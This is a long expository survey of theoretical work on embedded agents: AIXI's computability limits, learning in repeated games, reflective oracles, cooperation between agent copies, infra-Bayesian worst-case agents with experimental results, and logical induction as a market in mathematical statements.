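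AIXI avoids the lamp problem because no computer can run it. It predicts with a mixture of all computable hypotheses, and by Putnam's argument such a mixture can't itself be computable. AIXI is therefore not one of its own hypotheses, and none of those hypotheses can compute what AIXI will do. So a world that contains AIXI need not match any of them. The same problem arises when a second AIXI tries to predict the first.

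Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't close the gap between them and the predictor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers hypotheses that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. If the oracle always gives definite answers, the best predictor for those hypotheses needs more power than the oracle provides. If the hypotheses get a stronger oracle, the best predictor needs more power than that one provides too.

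### Two learners in each other's worlds

The lamp was built to defeat one predictor, but two agents that are only trying to win a game can also defeat each other's predictions. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players who repeat a game indefinitely will learn to predict each other as long as each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This requirement on the priors is the "grain of truth" condition again.

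The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each believes that the other chooses at random, like a biased coin, and tries to learn the bias, treating every bias as possible. A player with these beliefs will calculate which side has the better expected payoff and choose it with certainty, switching when the evidence favors the other side. Neither player is therefore choosing at random, so each has given zero probability to what the other is actually doing. Nachbar (2003) remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one.

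Nachbar proves that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once:

- If the opponent uses any strategy that a player considers possible, the player learns to predict it.
- Each player has a best strategy among those that the other considers possible.
- The beliefs are diverse, which means roughly that they don't arbitrarily leave out strategies much like the ones they include.

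The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy chosen so that anyone who learned to predict it would see that the original strategy was a mistake. Diversity ensures that a player's beliefs include these twins. If she could learn to predict the twin of her own strategy, that strategy can't have been her best choice. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, had already shown that players who optimise with diverse beliefs each choose something the other had ruled out. The later paper extends this to players who randomise and accept nearly optimal strategies.

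Players can satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition if their beliefs happen to fit together, but relying on that fit means assuming much of the agreement that learning was supposed to produce. Nachbar traces the difficulty to an observation by the statistician Philip Dawid. Loosely speaking, a Bayesian who considers a wide enough range of processes predicts by a rule more complicated than any process in that range. Two such learners therefore can't both include the other's rule in the range they consider, because each would have to be more complicated than the other.

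These results concern Bayesian players, but *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) shows that in some games no learning rule works, Bayesian or not. In its example, A wins if two pennies match and B wins if they don't. The loser buys the winner a snack, and how the pennies fell determines which one. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

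If either player is certain to choose a particular side, a good predictor on the other side will foresee it and respond with certainty too. One of the two will then want to switch, so no pair of definite choices fits with two correct predictions. At least one player must intend to randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value. Suppose B would gain $3 from winning with heads and $2 from winning with tails, and would lose $2 either way by losing. If *p* is her probability that A plays heads, she is indifferent when

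$$3(1-p) - 2p = 2p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

If her forecast is 0.55 instead, heads is worth 5 cents more than tails, so she plays heads for certain. After ten rounds there are only about a million possible histories, so her learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts. Her tastes could be any numbers within a range, so the chance that one of those forecasts exactly matches them is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds.

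This argument assumes players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It concerns two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The payoffs are altered by small random amounts, and each player sees only the changes to their own. For almost all such changes, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The theorem requires perfectly rational players, since someone willing to ignore a 5-cent difference in payoff could keep randomising. It also doesn't apply when both players want to be predictable, as when drivers settle on a side of the road.

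An outside observer may still find regularities. Under some simple learning rules, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach an equilibrium, although the players still predict the next round poorly. According to Foster and Young, prediction is difficult for the players because each has to act on a prediction and the other can see the action.

### An agent that predicts its own actions too

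The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world would be to have it predict both its actions and its observations, instead of taking its actions as input. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result "joint AIXI" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a note of the same title, Wyeth (2025) writes that people often claimed AIXI couldn't work as an embedded agent, but he couldn't find a solid proof.

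Joint AIXI treats its history as one sequence of alternating actions and observations, and applies Solomonoff's mixture to all of it. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the agent considers an action, it treats that action as evidence, much as an evidential agent does, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that made it likely. But joint AIXI picks its actions by maximising reward, not by sampling from its own predictions, so the process that generates the history is outside its list of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

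In a simple test world, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI learns this pattern because "the reward copies the action" is one of its hypotheses. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture gives the whole sequence of rewards a probability that shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, while the probability under AIXI's mixture stays above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's, and the bound on log loss no longer holds for it, even relative to a hypothesis as simple as copying.

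*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before, when the remaining bits can be anything. Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so it always gives some probability to the sequence ending. An adversary avoids any next bit whose continuation still has much weight, until neither continuation does. The adversary's procedure is a short program that prints the sequence so far and then gets stuck. This program keeps a comparatively large weight, so the mixture gives a high probability to the sequence ending there. When the adversary repeats this with longer and longer blocks and doubles every bit, the mixture's probability for the copied bits never settles at 1.

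This failure is fairly mild. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct copy never falls below some positive constant. Most of the remaining probability goes to "the sequence ends", and very little to the wrong bit. For example, the mixture might give 0.30 to the right bit, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.69 to no bit. Dividing by the total for the two bits, which is called normalisation, raises the probability of the right one to 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97.

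Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised mixture eventually learns every computable pattern of this kind, however irregular the rest of the sequence is. Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI. In any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing observations, the probability that the normalised version assigns to the next observation converges to 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. Nobody has proved how fast this happens. The theorem also covers only the actions the agent takes, so joint AIXI could go on misjudging an action it never tries, like the trader who was never proved wrong about the $10 bill.

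It is still an open problem whether the result for the ordinary mixture extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. Kusum proves a version that allows for chance, but only for a different predictor built on reflective oracles, which randomise where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture that predicts whole histories but updates its weights without regard to how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions. This mixture does dominate AIXI's. The problem therefore seems to come from treating the agent's actions as evidence about the world, not from having hypotheses about the agent.

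It is also unclear whether joint AIXI would ever fail in practice, because nobody knows whether its policy would produce one of the bad action sequences. These sequences can't be computable, because if they were, the copying world's whole history would be computable too, and the mixture would learn it. But joint AIXI's policy isn't known to be computable, so it might still produce one. An agent running on a real computer would follow a computable policy, so in a computable world the ordinary guarantee would cover its entire history. However, Putnam's argument implies that such an agent could not calculate the mixture.

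## What can replace the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses?

A learner can deal with a world too complicated for its hypotheses in two ways. It can use a set of hypotheses large enough to include other agents as powerful as itself, but this requires a device that no computer can fully reproduce. It can also use hypotheses that describe only part of the world and plan for the worst case in the rest, but this can make it far too cautious.

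### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

The engineer's lamp made every computable predictor wrong by running a copy of it and doing the opposite of what the copy predicted. Giving the predictor an ordinary oracle doesn't help if the lamp can use the oracle too. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

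A reflective oracle *O* takes a program *M* and a number *p*, and answers the question "Is the probability that *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" *M* may consult the same oracle while it runs. If *M* is sure to finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers yes} \qquad\quad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers no}$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

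Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always saying no would be wrong too. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random. A lamp connected to this program would be on half the time, and a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. The forecaster would still lose 1 bit a minute, but nobody could do better, because the lamp would really be random.

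The same device lets two programs reason about each other. Let program A win a dollar if two pennies match and program B win a dollar if they differ, and let each have the other's code. If each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues have each program ask the oracle which of its moves is better instead. Suppose B plays heads with probability *p*. Then A expects to win *p* dollars by playing heads and 1 − *p* by playing tails. A writes a small helper program that outputs 1 with probability

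$$\frac{(\text{value of heads}) - (\text{value of tails}) + 1}{2} = \frac{p - (1-p) + 1}{2} = p$$

A then asks whether this probability is greater than ½, and plays heads if the answer is yes. B does the same with its own winnings. If A plays heads with probability *q*, B's helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

1. Suppose *p* is more than ½. The oracle must say yes to A, so A always plays heads and *q* is 1.
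2. B's helper then never outputs 1, so the oracle must say no to B. B always plays tails and *p* is 0, which contradicts step 1.
3. Supposing that *p* is less than ½ leads to a contradiction in the same way, so *p* must be exactly ½. So must *q*, because otherwise B would always play the same side.
4. Both questions are therefore ties, and the oracle answers each of them yes half the time.

Each program only tries to win as much as it can, yet both end up randomising with the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The oracle's rules allow no other probabilities, whereas Foster and Young's players had no reason to randomise with exactly the right ones.

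Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists and that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so if a game has several equilibria, as when drivers could all keep left or all keep right, the oracle determines which one the agents play. Sharing an oracle gives the agents some of the agreement they would otherwise have to reach by learning.

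A program can use the oracle to estimate any other program's probabilities by repeatedly halving the range. It first asks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty questions narrow the estimate to within about a millionth. But a program can never establish that a probability is exactly ½, so it can't reliably detect the ties at which the oracle answers at random.

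### Hypotheses that include equally powerful players

To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, players need a set of strategies that contains their best replies to their beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players are using. Adding the missing strategies one by one may never produce such a set. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, adding A's strategy to B's hypotheses changes B's beliefs, which may change B's best strategy. A then has to add B's new strategy to its hypotheses, which may change A's best strategy, and so on.

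Some small sets of strategies do work. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and every strategy in the set cooperates until either player defects, then defects for good. The strategies differ only in the round, if any, in which they defect first. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by using one too, for instance by defecting one round before the opponent probably will. But the set leaves out almost everything else a player might do, such as forgiving a single defection.

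*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle to build a much larger set, which contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce, including all the computable ones. The paper proves that, for a wide class of priors, the agent that plans perfectly using its beliefs about this set is also a program with access to the oracle. An environment containing such an agent therefore belongs to the set. Unlike AIXI, this agent is not more powerful than all of its own hypotheses, because it uses the same oracle they do.

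Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, concede in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That paper concentrated on agents that explore at random, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players simply maximise expected utility. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy, ζ, that dominates every strategy in the set, as a Bayesian mixture dominates its hypotheses. A player who uses ζ to predict each opponent will learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.

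From this, Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players do this in a computable game that repeats forever, their play eventually comes very close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy. The equilibrium may require randomising, although the players' aims don't include randomising.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which covers almost all payoffs but not every one. Wyeth and colleagues assume that the payoffs are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them. A number drawn at random from a range has zero chance of being computable, so computable payoffs can all fall among the exceptions to Foster and Young's theorem. Requiring computable payoffs is a mild restriction for a designer who writes the payoffs into a program.

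When players don't know which game they are in, a perfect Bayesian planner may decide that exploring is too dangerous and never learn which game it is. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. They show that some strategies of this kind work in every computable game with several players, in the sense that the probability that each strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time.

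All these strategies are limit-computable, which was surprising because the first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. A program's guesses at the right action therefore settle eventually, but an agent with a deadline would have to act on a guess that might still change. The theorem shows that mutual prediction is consistent, but it doesn't establish how much computing an agent needs to predict a rival by a deadline.

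### An agent that learns to predict itself

The same machinery filled a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions using a weighted mixture of policies it might be following, whereas AIXI plans all of its later actions perfectly. At each step, Self-AIXI picks the action that would yield the most reward if it then behaved as predicted.

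Self-AIXI improves only its current action, but the improved actions become part of its history, so the mixture can learn to predict further improvements. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's without the exhaustive planning. One assumption is that the mixture learns to predict Self-AIXI's real policy. Catt and colleagues had not proved that any mixture would, but two groups (Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al.) have since shown independently that reflective oracles can provide one that does.

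Self-AIXI models itself but still treats itself as separate from the world. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. So if it finds itself cooperating, it learns nothing about what a copy of it will do.

The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory can learn from their own actions in this way. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" λ, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action the agent is considering, and *e* what it might observe next. The agent predicts

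$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\;\lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

The weight *w* of each universe depends on the history and the action. An action can therefore change the prediction in two ways, by affecting what happens within a universe and by being evidence about which universe is real. An *embedded best response* is a policy that earns the most expected reward according to these predictions.

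This is evidential decision theory applied to a whole sequence of choices. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to causal decision theory because it allows more cooperation, and current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of an intervention. Neither reason resolves Neal's objection, in which people who took one box were richer only because of the group they came from.

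### Cooperation between agents that may be copies

In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are copies. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation.

Let *c* be an agent's probability that its opponent is a copy, and let *q* be the chance that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. A copy will make the same choice as the agent, so the expected rewards are

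$$\text{cooperate: } 2c + (1-c)\,2q \qquad\quad \text{defect: } c + (1-c)(1 + 2q)$$

Cooperating is worth 2*c* − 1 more than defecting, whatever *q* is, so the agent cooperates once it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

Suppose *c* starts at 0.2. Both agents defect in the first round, and each sees that the other did too. A copy was certain to defect, but an unrelated opponent might have cooperated, so *c* rises. The second column of this table is an invented assumption about unrelated opponents, and the third follows from Bayes' rule.

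| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated opponent would have defected every time | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fourth round on. If the opponent were not a copy and defected in that round, the agent would lose one round's reward, drop the idea that it faced a copy, and go back to defecting.

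The outcome depends on the prior. If 10% of unrelated opponents would defect forever, copies end up cooperating only if *c* starts above 1/11. Below that, they defect forever, because even endless agreement is not enough evidence that they are alike.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a high starting value, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents. Such a prior can also lower the upper bound on the agent's total log loss, a measure of its prediction error. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies. If the agent treats its own policy and its opponent's as unrelated, any particular pair has a probability of one in a million, and the bound is about 20 bits. If it instead gives a 20% chance to the opponent being a copy, a matching pair has a probability of about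 1 in 5,000, and the bound falls to about 12 bits. For a pair that doesn't match, the bound rises by only a third of a bit. The actual losses may differ much less than these upper bounds do.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

When agents' beliefs match what actually happens and each agent makes an embedded best response to its own beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues call the result a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. They prove that the agents' play eventually comes as close as one likes to such an equilibrium, with probability as near 1 as one likes, provided that three conditions hold:

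- The agent's mixture gives the true universe a grain of truth.
- The mixture gives every possible history and action a positive probability. They call this a "grain of uncertainty". It prevents the division by zero that occurred in the five-and-ten problem.
- The game repeats forever, and each player sees every move and knows its own rewards.

A weaker version covers games in which players see different things.

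The grain-of-truth condition is harder to check here than for an ordinary learner, because the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior. Changing the prior therefore changes the universe that the prior has to include. In the example of the copies, the check is easy because "defect three times and then cooperate" is one of the policies on the agents' list. For the general case, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle approach and prove that a "reflective universal inductor" exists. This is an idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

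The theorem also barely constrains beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Suppose two agents always cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the other would defect too. Since neither ever defects, nothing they observe will contradict this belief. The belief is true if the agents are copies of each other, but two unrelated agents could also hold it, and they would be wrong about what they could gain by defecting. Garrabrant's rich trader kept its false bets about the $10 bill for the same reason.

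Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by defining an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents share one probability distribution that determines what would follow from an action none of them takes. Something has to supply that distribution, and they suggest it could be nature, as with genetic relatives, or a designer who makes an agent play against itself. The agents converge to such an equilibrium only under additional conditions.

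They regard their theory as an idealised picture of current AI models, which also use a single model to predict both their own actions and their observations. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem assumes exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network may not perform.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator known as Diffractor introduced in 2020, doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the whole world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might be observed. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set *S* of such probability distributions, with no opinion about which of them is right. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each action by the worst case in the set and picks the action whose worst case is best:

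$$\text{best action} = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\mu \in S} \; E_\mu[\text{reward} \mid a]$$

Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the chance of a shut gate is between 10% and 40%. The short way then takes between 13 and 22 minutes on average, and the long way always takes 18. The robot takes the long way, because 18 minutes is less than 22. With a single estimate of 20%, it would have expected the short way to take 16 minutes and gone that way.

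The fair coin shows both the benefit and the drawback. The Bayesian agent with two false hypotheses was willing to pay 66 cents for a ticket worth 50. An agent whose hypothesis is "heads comes up between 1/3 and 2/3 of the time" values the ticket at 33 cents, so it never overpays. But it also turns down the ticket at 40 cents, which is 10 cents less than it is worth.

If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's real expected reward is at least the worst-case value over the set. The hypothesis therefore has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe everything. For example, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require every second bit to repeat the one before and leave the other bits unconstrained. Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn this pattern because all its hypotheses have to predict the other bits too.

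So infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, since the truth still has to lie in one of the agent's sets. The set of all possible distributions always contains the truth, but it doesn't help the agent choose, because every action then has the same terrible worst case. To be useful, a set has to exclude some distributions, which may include the true one.

Learning theorists usually state guarantees in terms of regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would have. The average regret per round shrinks to zero if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but it may not if total regret grows in proportion to them. An agent that can't find out which environment in a set is real can't be expected to match the best policy for that environment, so a more natural benchmark is the best worst-case reward across the set. The theoretical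 work on infra-Bayesianism includes regret guarantees, but the first working agent has only a weaker one, which allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Updating without changing the plan

Choosing by the worst case creates a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B, and it will see a red or a green light, each with probability ½. If the light is green, it earns nothing in world A and 20 in world B. If the light is red, it can take a safe reward of 4 or a gamble that earns 10 in world A and nothing in world B.

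| | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the light: plan to gamble on red | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Before the light: plan to play safe on red | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| After red, counting only what is still to come: gamble | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After red, counting only what is still to come: play safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before the light appears, gambling is the better plan. World A is the worse case at that point, because in world B a green light might bring 20. If the agent stops counting that possible 20 once it sees red, world B becomes the worse case and the agent abandons its plan.

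The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by attaching a scale λ and an offset *b* to each distribution μ, so that its value is

$$\lambda\, E_\mu[\text{reward}] + b$$

When an observation rules out a branch, the update adds that branch's expected reward to the offset. After the red light, both worlds have a scale of ½. World A has an offset of 0, and world B has an offset of 10, which is the expected reward from the green light that didn't come on. The agent therefore calculates the same values as it did before the light came on, and still gambles. The updateless agent in counterfactual mugging similarly sticks to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset no longer affects the choice and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

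### Tests of a working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working agent of this kind and tests it on small problems. Most are bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out.

As a check, the researchers gave the agent a single distribution and ran it and an ordinary Bayesian agent on the same four bandit problems. The two behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

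In another test, the first arm paid out with a probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The probabilities could change every round, perhaps chosen by an opponent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, because 0.4 is a better worst case than 0.3. Its expected payout could fall at most 0.3 a round below the other arm's, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulled the first. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, and that the infra-Bayesian agent would never switch, even if the first arm kept paying more.

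They then tried a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The agent took one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when she was right less often, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, and worst-case reasoning contributed little or nothing.

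The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm that rewarded more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000. A "safe" world had no such trap. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm rewarded more often, but used only worst-case reasoning about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. "Greedy" agents always chose the arm that looked best. Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world.

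| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
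| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so it pulled that arm 99 times to avoid a trap that almost none of the worlds contained.

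The Bayesian agent's prior had to be very wrong for it to fail so badly. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average. Once an agent knows which arm pays better, avoiding that arm is worthwhile if the chance of a risky world is above

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 9.6} = 0.04$$

A Bayesian agent that initially assigned a 5% probability to a risky world would therefore have had reason to be careful, but the researchers set their agent's initial probability at 1%.

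None of these experiments tests what happens when the true world is missing from the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses. In the test with the two ranges, the true world could be missing only for the Bayesian agents, since each was certain of a single combination of probabilities. In the trap test, the Bayesian agent with the bad prior had risky worlds among its hypotheses but gave them too little weight. The infra-Bayesian agent did well there because the researchers had included the trap among its possible worlds and told it to treat that danger as a worst case. If they hadn't thought of the trap, neither agent would have had any reason to avoid it.

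## How can an agent assign probabilities to results it has not yet computed?

Whether an agent plans for the worst case or updates by Bayes' rule, it still has to work out what its hypotheses imply. A real agent may know exactly which rule governs something but be unsure what the rule yields, because it hasn't finished the calculation. This is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory does not allow for it.

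### A digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows its program could still be unsure of the output because they don't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. They could also be unsure because they haven't worked out the answer, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. They can remove this second kind of uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything new.

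The probability axioms don't allow the second kind of uncertainty. They require that if *A* logically implies *B*, then

$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

Consider the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If it is true, it is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, and 1 + 1 = 2 has probability 1, so the statement about π must have probability 1 too. If it is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives it a probability of 0. Anyone who answers "10%" therefore breaks the axioms of probability, although 10% seems the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

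A machine can compute any digit of pi if it has enough time. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no machine can satisfy the probability axioms for the whole of arithmetic. Suppose a program could calculate, to any precision, a probability for every arithmetical sentence, with probability 1 for every theorem. A machine could then go through the sentences one at a time, accepting either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first finds to have a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of them always does. This would produce a computable list that settles every question in arithmetic without contradicting any theorem, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

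Probabilities that satisfy the axioms can at best be limit-computable, like AIXI's choices: a program's guesses converge to the final value, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless to a finite reasoner. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve.

Philosophers knew about the problem long before this proof. I. J. Good pointed out in 1950 that the axioms require logical omniscience, and he proposed weaker conditions for limited reasoners. In 1967 Leonard Savage remarked that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if that cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking discussed the remark that year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept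 a set of bets that is certain to lose. But to sell someone a losing bet on a digit of π, a bookie has to know the digit. Hacking therefore held people responsible only for the logical facts they know. Daniel Garber applied a similar idea to science in 1983. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's theory explained it, yet it counted as strong new evidence for the theory. A perfect Bayesian would already have taken the orbit into account. Garber suggested that scientists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the oddity. These proposals allow a reasoner to be unsure of a theorem, but they don't determine how sure it should be before it has a proof.

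### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues answer that question by limiting the bookie's computing power. Their method, logical induction, treats each mathematical statement as an asset worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The asset's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement.

Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a public list. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders then buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program that decides how many shares to trade at each possible set of prices. Its running time can grow no faster than some power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

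Many of the shares a trader holds will be in statements that nobody has settled yet. To value them, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. Each labelling *W* gives a value to the trader's total holdings. If *Tᵢ* is the trade on day *i* and *Dₙ* is the list on day *n*, these values form the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\;\; W \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\}$$

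A trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader's possible losses are bounded while its gains can grow without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "*A* or *B*" is a theorem but neither *A* nor *B* is provable, and shares in *A* and *B* cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 once "*A* or *B*" is on the list.

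Setting the prices looks circular, because they have to allow for trades that depend on them. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

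The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It goes through an endless list of efficient traders, taking more of them into account each day.
2. It cuts back each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget.
3. It combines the orders into those of one large trader, built so that it would exploit any market that a trader on the list could exploit.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader has nothing worth buying or selling. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that they exist.

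As a simple example, suppose one trader buys 30 shares for every cent the price is below 70 cents and sells 30 for every cent it is above. Another buys 10 shares for every cent the price is below 30 cents and sells 10 for every cent it is above. At 60 cents, the first trader buys 300 shares and the second sells 300. These orders cancel, so the algorithm sets the price at 60 cents.

### What the market learns

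Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from this one criterion. The most striking is that prices can become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each new input, and no proof covers all inputs at once. The only way to prove "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" may be to run the program, which might take until long after day *n*. Yet the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1. If it kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar, gaining at least 5 cents each time and never risking more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. Once enough have turned out right, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

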